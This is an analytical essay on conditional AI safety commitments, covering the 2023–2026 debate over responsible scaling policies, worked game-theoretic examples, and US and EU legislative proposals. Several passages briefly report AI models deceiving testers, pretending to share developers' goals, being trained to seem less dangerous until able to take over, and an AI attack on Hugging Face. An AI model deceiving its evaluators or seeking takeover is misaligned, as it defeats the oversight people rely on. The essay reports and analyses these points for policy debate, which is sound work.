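Karnofsky had predicted that Anthropic would be more candid about its models once candour would do it less harm, and the events of 2026 partly support his prediction. In February, the company struggled to show that Opus 4.6 was below a much lower threshold for AI research, but decided that it was. Nine months after removing the pause, it accepted that the higher threshold had been met, based on a forecast. In the example above, D had fallen from 100 to 10, so a company that thought the chances were even would now speak up.

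The models had also improved a great deal in those nine months, which could explain the difference without any change in the company's candour. D was already low in August, yet Anthropic told the public only that the figure was less than two. Privately, it had an estimate just under two and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. If a low D were enough to make a company candid, the August report should have included both the estimate and that doubt.

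By November, silence had become riskier. Investors can sue a company whose prospectus leaves out an important risk, and METR had just reported publicly that Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as before. Suppose this raised F from 150 to 300. A company that thought the chances were even would then declare even if D were still 100, because half of 300 is 150, which is more than D. November's legal and public pressure explains the declaration at least as well as February's policy change does.

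Anthropic may even have gained something by disclosing that its research was accelerating. The prospectus presented this as a warning, but a buyer of shares might welcome it.

OpenAI's conduct in August is better evidence that a company will sometimes make a declaration that could set back its own work, since its framework still called for a halt when it said that Astra might be Critical. But OpenAI said so within weeks of its own models' attack on Hugging Face, when staying silent and turning out to be wrong would have been unusually damaging.

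## Whether a conditional deal costs those who expect the trigger soon

By the time Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met its AI research threshold, its policy no longer included the long pause that the 2023 version might have required. A pessimist who had backed the 2023 version from the start had waited three years for the pause. Some critics think she should have refused the deal in 2023 and campaigned for immediate limits on AI instead. They say that by accepting, she postponed the argument until her side was weaker.

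In the worked example, dropping her campaign cost her 30. That figure would be right if the campaign had a one-in-six chance of winning the same safeguards by law, because she values them at 300 after costs and thinks the trigger has a 60 percent chance of firing. But it ignores the possibility of a second attempt. Let s be the chance that an immediate campaign succeeds, and k the chance that the signers of a conditional deal keep their word. If her first choice fails, she can campaign when the trigger is close. Her chance of success then is r if she spent the intervening years on the deal, and r′ if she spent them campaigning. Her overall chance of getting the safeguards is

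k + (1 − k)r with the deal

s + (1 − s)r′ with an immediate campaign

Suppose s is one in six and k is 20 percent.

| Effect of campaigning early | r | r′ | Chance with the deal | Chance with an immediate campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It uses up political support | 30% | 20% | 44% | 33% |
| It builds political support | 20% | 30% | 36% | 42% |

The better choice changes even though s and k stay the same. Much of the dispute since 2023 has been about whether early campaigning makes later campaigning harder or easier. People also dispute the formula's assumption that she can't do both at once.

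### The 2023 case for a conditional pause

Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who later defended the company's promise as clear, argued in 2023 that responsible scaling policies were "pauses done right". He reasoned that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it, so they should ask companies and governments to adopt that condition.

He expected companies to agree because the strictest terms would apply only to future models, and people give up possible future profits more readily than profits they already have. Governments would then turn the promises into law. He thought they were good at handling cases where 80 percent of companies had accepted a safety standard and the rest were moving ahead without it. He also thought small early victories would bring more influence, and wanted people to keep lobbying governments in the meantime.

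Hubinger was right that companies would sign, but future profits eventually become present ones.

Another contributor to the 2023 debate made a fuller case for waiting, arguing that researchers would learn more about safety by studying stronger models. Evidence of danger would also become easier to understand, so people might later support a longer pause than they would in 2023. The contributor added that most people could accept that nobody should build a very dangerous AI system, whereas a ban on anything stronger than the best model of the day would force companies to abandon work already under way.

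This contributor conceded that an immediate pause was easier to explain and harder for companies to game. But they opposed, with moderate confidence, any campaign to build public pressure for a pause, partly because companies would respond with safety work that only looked good. A pessimist who followed this advice would have given up campaigning for a pause.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected much more from responsible scaling policies than a few years' delay. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he estimated that very good ones could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. He told a sceptical commenter that this assumed international regulation, because voluntary promises would not be enough, and political will close to what a global moratorium would need, though still significantly less. He also wrote that a sufficiently competent state would regulate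 immediately, and that company policies would make this easier by giving regulators existing practices to learn from.

Christiano's tenfold estimate therefore only weakly supports the deal the pessimist was actually offered. Most of the benefit depended on governments acting later, which is what r measures.

### Objections from the same year

Critics worried early on about losing their chance to object. One participant in the 2023 dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* feared that, as more safety researchers came to depend on AI companies for their careers, few people with any standing would be free to withdraw their support if the promises proved empty.

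The other participant was more hopeful, giving a 60 percent chance that Anthropic would spell out its ASL-4 tests and some specific safeguards within two years, provided no model triggered ASL-3 first. The first participant worried about the other 40 percent, in which the policy would have reduced pressure on Anthropic without producing those tests and safeguards. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, before the two years were up, so nobody can score the forecast. But the company had by then dropped its promise to define ASL-4 first, so the worry was reasonable.

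Akash Wasil, another critic, told Hubinger that policymakers might come away with too favourable an impression of the policies. *Responsible Scaling Policies are risk management done wrong* (2023) predicted that the framework would do harm by default, and proposed building on the risk management that other industries use. Habryka doubted the tests. In a comment on *ARC Evals responsible scaling policies*, he argued that developers would train models to seem less dangerous until the models were powerful or widespread enough to take over. If he was right, the pessimist who waits for clearer evidence could end up with less clear evidence.

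Commenters on Christiano's post also argued about candour. Christiano had written that a world united around reducing catastrophic risk could do even better with a long, well-enforced global pause. One reader thought this needed to be "shouted from the rooftops" because the public would otherwise hear "responsible scaling" and assume that carrying on was safe.

Another commenter disagreed, comparing this to making climate scientists call for the end of capitalism because that would theoretically solve climate change. The reply was that people can say a pause would work best without campaigning for it. Politicians would then at least know that the experts' only objection was practical.

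In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Karnofsky said what he would ideally want while promoting a compromise. He was undecided about whether to campaign for any particular policy, and worried that people would mistake his silence for opposition to stronger measures.

### Practice in stopping

By mid-2026, some people were arguing for a pause as soon as possible. They thought governments would need time to stop AI development after deciding to, and that everyone would be in danger until it stopped. They also thought a first pause would make a second one easier, because officials would already have set up the systems for it and the public would have seen that a pause was possible.

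Waiting matters most to people who expect the trigger soon. If it takes four years to win a law and start enforcing it, an optimist who expects the trigger in 2050 can wait until 2046 to begin, but a pessimist who expects it in two years is already two years late and falls further behind with each year she spends on something else. Both can sign the same deal in good faith, but nearly all the harm from waiting will still fall on the pessimist.

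Opponents doubted that practice always helps. One pointed out that after the COVID-19 pandemic, many people judged the restrictions harshly and opposition had time to organise. Another commenter replied that pausing AI research would hardly disturb most people's lives. That difference is real, but investors and AI companies would notice a pause at once and could organise against the next one.

An early pause could also let China catch up without making anyone visibly safer, and voters might then refuse to support another. One participant who raised this danger thought an early pause was about as likely to help the chances of a later one as to hurt them, which would make r and r′ roughly equal.

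Others questioned whether governments are that slow. The US government had just put controls on Anthropic's Fable model, and they thought it could quickly order American companies to stop if it wanted to. But such an order would cover only one country, and they accepted that building the political will could take years.

### Habryka and Karnofsky in 2026

Habryka wrote in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that, about three years earlier, people worried about AI had been choosing between two strategies. He and others wanted to tell policymakers that progress was already too fast and should be slowed directly. Most of the money and talent, he said, went instead to organisations that tested models and to people who persuaded companies to make promises based on the tests. He wrote that "if-then commitments are dead" and called the effort a huge waste of resources.

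He wasn't arguing that the world should have stopped in 2023. He had in mind measures such as making developers liable for harm, halting data centre construction, licensing AI companies and taxing AI chips. He would judge a measure by how much it slowed AI now and how much easier it made a further slowdown. Above all, he thought people should have explained the risk of extinction plainly to policymakers, because nearly all those he had seen study it seriously concluded that they had to prevent superintelligence.

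Karnofsky agreed that support for slowing AI as much as safety required had fallen well short of his hopes, but he thought this counted even more heavily against campaigns for an immediate pause. He had seen rules that made companies report large training runs, but almost no interest in limiting their size. Meanwhile, testing for dangerous capabilities and adding matching safeguards had significantly changed how companies behaved.

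Karnofsky also objected that Habryka was comparing a very broad category, anything that might slow AI directly, with the narrow project of getting companies to adopt one kind of policy. He thought it fairer to compare campaigns for a deliberate slowdown with campaigns for these policies, or to compare the two general approaches. He believed the conditional side did better in both comparisons.

Karnofsky and Habryka disagreed mainly about how to prepare for a pause, and less than it may seem about when it should happen. Karnofsky thought a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at the point implied by Anthropic's original policy, because it would have averted almost no risk and researchers would have lost chances to learn. Habryka said the best time to halt would probably be when AI reached the capabilities he expected in early 2027.

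### What people can check

Laws are the easiest part of the record to examine, but Karnofsky and Habryka classify them differently. Karnofsky counts California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for AI developers as successes for the conditional approach, and GovAI also traces several laws partly to company frameworks. Habryka counts the EU AI Act on his side because it places duties on developers as soon as it takes effect, rather than only once a model crosses a capability threshold. His other examples, a Californian liability bill and calls to halt data centre construction, were proposals.

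The record supports Karnofsky on what governments had adopted by early 2026. But many of those rules require companies to publish safety policies and follow them, whereas a pessimist wanted the safeguards themselves. Habryka's claim that no company had signed up to if-then commitments is too strong, given the Seoul signatures and OpenAI's framework. OpenAI's pause on some Astra work a few months later also suggests he declared such commitments dead too soon.

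The estimate of wasted talent fell over the course of the debate. Habryka first guessed that about 60 percent of the field's talent and funding had moved to plans of this kind. He also thought that almost half of all safety researchers worked at Anthropic, mostly on work organised around its policy. When Karnofsky challenged this, Habryka admitted that he had overstated the share, and put the policy's influence at 15 to 20 percent of the work there. If half the field is at Anthropic, that is 7.5 to 10 percent of the field, before adding people at METR and other companies.

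METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said that only two or three of its employees had held full-time technical safety jobs before joining. Another commenter went through the staff list and named more than a dozen people with a history in the field. Barnes replied that most of them had been students, grant-makers or part-time researchers. Habryka answered that he had never meant only technical researchers, since he thought people who could communicate or start organisations were more valuable. A political campaign would also have needed those people, so his complaint could hold even if her figure is right.

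*Ryan Greenblatt's quick takes* gives some independent support for the idea that people neglected this work. Greenblatt thought AI policy groups had been surprisingly successful against companies such as Google, Meta and Amazon, and worried that safety researchers overlooked jobs at these groups because the jobs seemed lower in status. If small groups did this well, more staff might have achieved more, though the easiest victories may have come first.

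### Defenders who changed their minds

At least two early supporters have revised their views. Hubinger lost confidence in his 2023 plan once governments seemed unlikely to turn the policies into law. In the thread under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, another former defender told Habryka that Habryka's view had "aged better than mine" and promised to explain why, but still disagreed with significant parts of Habryka's latest argument.

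Karnofsky has also changed his mind about firm promises. He said in an interview that some companies had made commitments they may have meant at the time but wouldn't keep, and that this hadn't been very productive. Barnes thinks METR's broad purpose is still to tell the world how dangerous current models are, though she says she may once have put more emphasis on conditional commitments.

These admissions lower the estimate of k, the chance that signers keep their word, but they are much weaker evidence about s. Someone can decide that the promises were weak and still think a campaign for immediate limits would have failed.

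In the 2023 comments on *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, one sceptic of such policies guessed that the alternative, a strong international treaty, would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe from about 60 percent to 50 percent. In March 2026, they added a note withdrawing the estimate but gave no new one, so the change could favour either side.

### Public opinion in late 2026

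The polls of autumn 2026 suggest that the pessimists did not lose public support by waiting. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a national survey in which nearly two thirds of adults held that view. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports that eight in ten adults in the same survey thought the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control.

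Some pollsters asked voters about stronger measures. About two thirds supported a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) reports that more than half opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

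Habryka can fairly cite these results, since many voters seem ready to restrict AI before a company announces that it has crossed a threshold, and Karnofsky's gloomier judgement predates these polls. But the results also help those who advised waiting in 2023, because they predicted that support would grow as models became more capable. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which fits a conditional pause at least as well as an immediate one.

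None of these polls shows a trend by itself, since that would require asking the same question in both 2023 and 2026. People may also support a bill in a survey without caring enough to change their vote. Fortune reports that Americans had little confidence in either party to manage AI, so politicians may not be able to tell from widespread worry what voters want them to do.

Karnofsky's account of events is harder to reconcile with his defence of waiting. If hopes for strict regulation were near their peak in 2023, as he believes, the pessimists used their best political opportunity to pursue company policies. But Habryka said in early 2026 that political support was about where he had expected, or slightly better, which suggests that the pessimists' political position hadn't weakened much.

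Companies have also changed their positions. In June 2026, Anthropic made a conditional promise too, writing that it expected it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. An organiser of protests outside AI companies' offices claims that an earlier march helped bring about a similar statement from OpenAI, but says the evidence is private. If the claim is true, direct pressure worked within months.

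Karnofsky's account implies that an immediate campaign in 2023 had almost no chance of success. If the chance was 2 percent, the pessimist in the worked example would have lost 3.6 units by giving up the campaign, compared with 30 if it was one in six. Nobody can test how 2023 would have gone with more lobbyists and fewer people writing company policies. The 2026 polls can't show which figure was closer either, because the voters polled had seen three more years of AI progress than the voters a 2023 campaign would have had to persuade.

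## Ways to make a conditional agreement hold

Once the trigger fires, a signer that cares only about its own gains and losses complies if its net loss from the safeguards (C − B) is no more than what it would lose by leaving (E). People designing an agreement can therefore try to raise E, lower C or raise B. They can also change who decides whether the trigger has fired, or find out, before anyone signs, who will want to leave.

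### Fines for breaking a published framework

California's SB 53 makes it more expensive for AI developers to abandon their safety commitments. Since 1 January 2026, companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue have had to publish a safety framework and follow it. If one of them doesn't, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But a company can rewrite its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

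New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice have a harder time escaping their commitments by rewriting their frameworks. They sign voluntarily, to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. A signatory must send each new version of its framework to the EU's AI Office within five business days of confirming it, and the new version must still meet the code's requirements. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

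The American laws make early amendments public, while the European code also makes them somewhat harder to adopt. But companies still write their own criteria for acceptable risk under the code, which leaves them some room to loosen a framework.

Requiring the harm sceptic to publish his reasons for amending the promise has a small effect in the worked example. Without that requirement, he can amend early and lose 10, or wait and lose 50 by leaving if the trigger fires, so he amends once he puts the chance of firing above 20 percent. If having to publish raises the loss from amending to 15, he waits until he puts the chance above 30 percent. If a heavy fine for leaving also makes him prefer to comply and lose 60, he amends above 25 percent, so the fine undoes part of the benefit of making him publish.

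Companies may also respond to fines by promising less. GovAI notes that Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. A company with two documents can keep its ambitious promises out of the one that courts enforce, though there may be good administrative reasons for having both.

A notice period would deal with early amendment more directly. A company could strengthen its policy at once, but any change that weakened it would take effect only after a year, unless an outside body agreed to it sooner. If the company expected a burdensome trigger to fire in six months, it couldn't weaken the policy in time without that body's agreement. If it found that a safeguard was useless, it could take its evidence to the outside body. People would argue about which changes count as weakening, as they could over Anthropic's 2025 footnote about insiders, but they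 would do so before the change took effect.

### When a firm promise is the wrong one

Karnofsky's main objection to these methods is that a firm promise can force a company to do the wrong thing. A promise makes bad behaviour harder later if the people who wrote it foresaw the future well, but otherwise it makes good behaviour harder. He thinks AI changes so fast that poor foresight is common, and says good commitments have been harder to write than he expected.

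He also worries that staff who have to carry out a promise they consider unreasonable may work hard to satisfy its wording while neglecting its purpose, and come to resent safety work in general. This often diverts the people who care most about reducing risk from more useful work.

How much this matters depends on how likely the promised safeguards are to turn out to be the right ones, and how likely a company free to choose would be to adopt them if they were. Suppose the right safeguards are worth a net 300, as they are to the pessimist, and the wrong ones cost 100 and avert nothing. Suppose also that a company free to choose never adopts the wrong ones.

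| Chance that the promised safeguards are right | Expected value of a firm promise | Expected value of a free hand, if the company adopts the right safeguards with probability h | The firm promise is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 220 | 240h | h is below about 92% |
| 40% | 60 | 120h | h is below 50% |

People who trust Anthropic's judgement and doubt that anyone could have written good rules in 2023 will agree with Karnofsky, while those who expect the company to choose badly under commercial pressure will want the firm promise even if the rules are probably wrong. Karnofsky concedes that vague policies leave more room for motivated reasoning, so the two sides disagree mostly about how likely the rules are to be wrong and how likely the company is to choose badly.

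Karnofsky's objection is weaker against promises about procedure. A company can safely bind itself to publish its test results, or to get outside consent before weakening a safeguard, without knowing which safeguards it will need. The objection is also weaker against a law that sets a goal and lets a regulator revise the details. The regulator then has the discretion that Karnofsky wants for the company, and doesn't lose sales by using it strictly.

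### Laws that apply to every developer

A law that binds all the leading companies can change every term of the rule. It raises E through penalties and lowers C, because a company that has to delay a model no longer loses customers to rivals that carry on. In the worked example, 80 of the harm sceptic's 100 was income lost during a delay. If half of that income would have gone to rivals that the law now also binds, his cost falls to 60 and his net loss to 20, so he stays even with his old exit cost of 50. The law also raises the harm the pessimist expects the safeguards to avert, from 80 when one company adopts them to 400 when all do.

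In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations asked the Senate for binding standards set by government instead of by AI companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals Congress had by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

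| Proposal | Who tests the models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval that every advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Set safety standards, block releases, and limit how fast capabilities grow |

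These proposals would treat an uncertain test result differently. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a developer that received an emergency order could request a quick hearing at which the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Each violation could cost $10 million a day, or $300 million over a month, which is enough to matter even to a large company. But a Secretary who could show only that a model might be dangerous could lose the hearing. Under the MONITOR Act, a model in the zone of ambiguity would stay unreleased until someone approved it. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

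The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would require models to be tested before a company uses them internally, as well as before release. The regulator could also require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow the regulator to ban fully automated AI research. Rep. Sara Jacobs presents the bill as a way to ensure that "Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

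The bill's main weakness is that most of its measures would start only 18 months after it passed, though the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. Someone who expects runaway AI research before then would have to rely on the emergency orders.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to other people. A fine for missing safeguards is more useful than liability for keeping the harm sceptic in the agreement. He expects little harm and therefore few successful lawsuits, but the fine costs him the same whatever he believes about the danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls liability vital but doubts that it is enough on its own. Amodei also wants to keep liability alongside regulation.

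### Legislatures can change their minds too

Putting a commitment into law moves the power to amend it from the company to the legislature, and legislatures use that power. New York's first version of the RAISE Act had penalties of $10 million and $30 million, but the state cut both by 90 percent before the law took effect.

Federal proposals have changed just as quickly. In June 2026, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released the Great American AI Act, a draft that could have overridden three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July version of the FRONTIER Act would still have stopped states from adding new duties to reduce catastrophic risk. By December, none of the three main proposals would have overridden stronger state laws. The pessimist would welcome that change, but it took only six months and could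 be reversed within another six months.

The companies a law would bind also help write it. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, 2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make a dangerous release harder to prevent. Six weeks later, Amodei was calling for much stronger rules. OpenAI has also changed its position. It openly supported licensing for powerful models in 2023 (CSIS, *Toward a Federal Framework*), then lobbied against SB 53, and then asked California to strengthen it.

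A harm sceptic who stood to lose 120 under a law would be willing to spend up to 120 to get it repealed. But he would have to campaign in public, persuade a majority, and keep complying in the meantime. By contrast, Anthropic needed only its board's approval to withdraw its pause commitment.

### Promises to slow down if others do

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a different kind of conditional agreement, offering to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that the company loosely modeled the offer on the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Anthropic gave few details of how this would work.

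If five companies each promise to slow down when the other four do, they all keep their word whether all of them slow down or none do, so they need something else to get them started, such as a shared date or a government order. They also need a way to check on one another, or each will wait for evidence that the others can't provide.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, tried to fill some of this gap in September with three steps:

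- Each company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did, and asked governments to require it of them.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked AI progress. Some of this would need government support because it raises legal problems.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

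The first step can begin with just one company's consent, and the access it provides would help check compliance in the second. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and according to Amodei, a White House accord had recommended similar steps across the industry.

The second step needs every company near the frontier to take part. In June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Stokel-Walker that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, partly because Elon Musk would never agree to one. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that three months later, Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both responded favourably to Amodei's plan. Giansiracusa was at least too confident about what Musk would say. But praising a plan is no harder than signing a conditional commitment was in 2023, and neither man had yet had to hold back a model under the plan.

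Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also supported the plan within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented and the US government called it a hoax. Nvidia's customers could slow down without Huang's consent, but the US government's consent matters a great deal because the second step needs its support and the third needs it to negotiate.

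Karpf objects to letting Amodei set the pace at all, and points out that Anthropic was ahead when he proposed slowing down. A slowdown that held every company to the same rate of progress would keep Anthropic in front, so a trailing company might fairly ask for different terms. Anthropic therefore has a selfish reason to want a slowdown, but its lead also makes the offer more believable, because a company that is ahead has less to gain from cheating.

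Amodei's legislative proposals, published on 30 November, include one closer to the original if-then commitment. Parekh summarises it as capability thresholds that would block training or deployment unless safety and security had improved to match. This resembles Anthropic's 2023 promise, but a government would enforce it on every company near the frontier. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

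### Smaller steps

A single demanding trigger presents the harm sceptic with his whole loss of 60 at once. Suppose instead that there are four triggers, each with safeguards that cost him 25 and avert 10, for a net loss of 15. If each fires, he thinks there is an even chance that the next one will too. His expected loss when the first fires is

15 + 7.5 + 3.75 + 1.875 ≈ 28

That is less than his exit cost of 50, so he complies. When the second fires, the first 15 is already gone and he expects to lose about 26 from then on, so he complies again. He could lose the full 60 without ever having a reason to leave. This works only because he is unsure about the later steps. If he knew at the start that all four would fire, he would expect to lose 60 and would leave at once.

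Companies can also choose safeguards that let them keep selling. Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's restricted access for security professionals both allowed this. Karnofsky hopes that companies will adopt more protections that don't slow them down, and that governments will then require those protections. He has found that policymakers care enormously about whether a measure is feasible without holding back the industry.

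The less demanding steps may never add up to enough protection, because partial safeguards may not each avert an equal share of the harm. If a thief can copy a model's weights until the last of four security measures is in place, the first three may avert almost nothing.

Anthropic's newest waiting period is a small first step. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first and to let an agency extend this substantially. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that waiting 14 days for each of six generations of models would add 84 days before a possible catastrophe. He considers this hopelessly inadequate for a company that thinks the danger is real, and believes Anthropic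 should stop regardless of what its competitors do.

The arithmetic is fair if Anthropic does nothing more than wait. A short wait might still be useful as practice, since staff have to work out which research counts and how to keep the model away from it. But Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic can end the wait without breaking its word and would lose almost nothing by doing so.

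### Paying the harm sceptic to stay

The harm sceptic would also stay if someone made up his loss. Once the trigger fires, the safeguards give the pessimist a net gain of 300 and the sceptic a net loss of 60. If she pays him 60, he loses nothing by complying, and she is still ahead by 240, or 210 after counting the 30 she lost by dropping her campaign. A payment of 10 would be enough to keep him, because leaving would cost him 50.

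The deal becomes unaffordable when AI is more valuable. If compliance costs him 300, he faces a net loss of 260 and needs a payment of 210 on top of his exit cost, but her own gain has fallen to 100. Three pessimists like her could raise the money together, but each would prefer the other two to pay.

The pessimists include researchers and campaigners, but the companies they would have to compensate can raise tens of billions of dollars. A government is the most plausible payer, since it can tax everyone who benefits from the safeguards. It could pay cash or promise to buy a company's products after a delay. The companies could instead pay into a common fund before any trigger fires, and a trustee would release the money only to a company that an outside judge had certified as complying. Competing companies might need legal permission to set this up.

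Paying for compliance also rewards a company for reaching the trigger. A company due a large payment would feel pressure to find that its models had dangerous capabilities, and perhaps to reach the trigger before its rivals. This is the opposite of the pressure Karnofsky had felt, which was to find that models lacked those capabilities. The company would also have a strong incentive to exaggerate its losses. Voters who want the government to restrict AI companies are unlikely to support paying them to comply.

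A deposit avoids most of these problems. If the harm sceptic deposited 10 with a trustee when he signed, and would forfeit it by leaving, his exit cost would rise from 50 to 60 and he would stay. At his 5 percent forecast, he would still expect to gain 2 by signing. The deposit would have to be much larger if the cost of compliance rose to 300, and both sides would again have to accept a judge.

### A judge who can stop a release

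Such a judge needs access to the evidence and the authority to act on it. METR had considerable access to Anthropic's data in 2026 but no authority to declare the threshold met. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's September plan would see more. They would check that a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. He compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. In November, he went further and proposed compulsory tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with the power to block both releases and internal training.

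Neutral judges help because they don't pay for the safeguards, so they can declare that a dangerous capability exists at a much lower probability than the company would require.

That is true only if the company can't punish the evaluator. Under the Great American AI Act, each large developer would have had to retain at least one private verification organisation licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) argues that private organisations are more agile than a federal regulator. But a verifier hired by a developer may worry about being rehired. The July FRONTIER Act tried to guard against this by having Congress's auditors report every year on whether the verifiers remained independent, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. In early December, the White House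 gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors, as Hashim and colleagues report.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with only about five frontier companies to assess, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry. It also criticises a proposed framework under which CAISI would have to test every model before release but couldn't block one. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, so an understaffed evaluator would in effect approve models by being slow. A rule that kept a model back until the tests were finished would instead make the developer want the evaluator to have plenty of staff. But it would also make an honest company wait whenever the government was late.

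Even a well-staffed outside judge would have to decide ambiguous cases, and could get them wrong. Government officials come under political pressure, just as company officials come under commercial pressure. An outside judge mainly ensures that a party that wants to leave the agreement can't also rule that the trigger hasn't fired.

### Assume the trigger fires tomorrow

These designs wouldn't need to be as strong if the signatories were willing to comply. The simplest way to check whether they are is to ask each of them, before signing, to assume that the trigger will fire tomorrow. This sets p, the probability that the trigger fires, to 1, so their forecasts don't affect the decision to sign.

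They should also assume that their product has become very valuable and consider what they would do if their rivals didn't comply. The table gives each signer's total gain or loss, including the immediate effects of signing.

| Signer | Trigger fires tomorrow, compliance costs 100 | Trigger fires tomorrow, compliance costs 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm sceptic | −55 | −255 |
| Timing sceptic | +55 | −145 |
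| Pessimist, if everyone complies | +270 | +70 |
| Pessimist, if she complies alone | −50 | −250 |

The first column shows how the two sceptics differ. The second shows that the timing sceptic's consent depends on what they would have to give up. The last row shows that even the pessimist needs to know what others will do. Each could then ask for different terms while there is still time to negotiate.

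Nobody seems to have pressed companies hard enough in 2023 on whether they would follow through. Karnofsky recalls assuming that companies knew what was achievable and would object to anything that wasn't. But a company that thinks a requirement will never apply has little reason to object to it. If Anthropic's leaders had assumed that the highest thresholds would be crossed the next day, they would have had to say whether they would stop for years while they learned to protect their models from hostile states.

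People can lie to pass this test. The harm sceptic gets his 5 for signing, so he may simply say yes. It helps to ask harder questions, such as which official would order the pause and which product the company would withdraw first. A company could also rehearse by stopping some work for a few days. The test would put off some signers, and far fewer than sixteen companies might have signed at Seoul if it had been used there. A pessimist who needs broad support for a law might reasonably prefer a long list of half-hearted signers, provided she doesn't count on them to comply.

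Advocates of a related check, "retroactive if-then commitments", want companies to act as if they had written their promises several years earlier. Someone writing in 2020 might have promised to pause if an AI system deceived people or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done these things, or come close, so the advocates argue that companies should pause at least until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and the companies have put them in place.

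Holding people to a promise they would have made in 2020 guards against them gradually getting used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them. But nobody made that promise in 2020, and anyone who invents it now can choose a condition they know has already been met. People have also learned since then that a model can deceive its testers without being able to do much damage, which is a legitimate reason to want a different trigger. Requiring researchers to agree before the pause ends could make it last indefinitely.

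The check is more convincing when it uses a promise someone actually made. For instance, Anthropic's November declaration about AI research could have required a long pause under its old policy. The company can argue that the old terms were unwise, but not that its critics made them up in hindsight.
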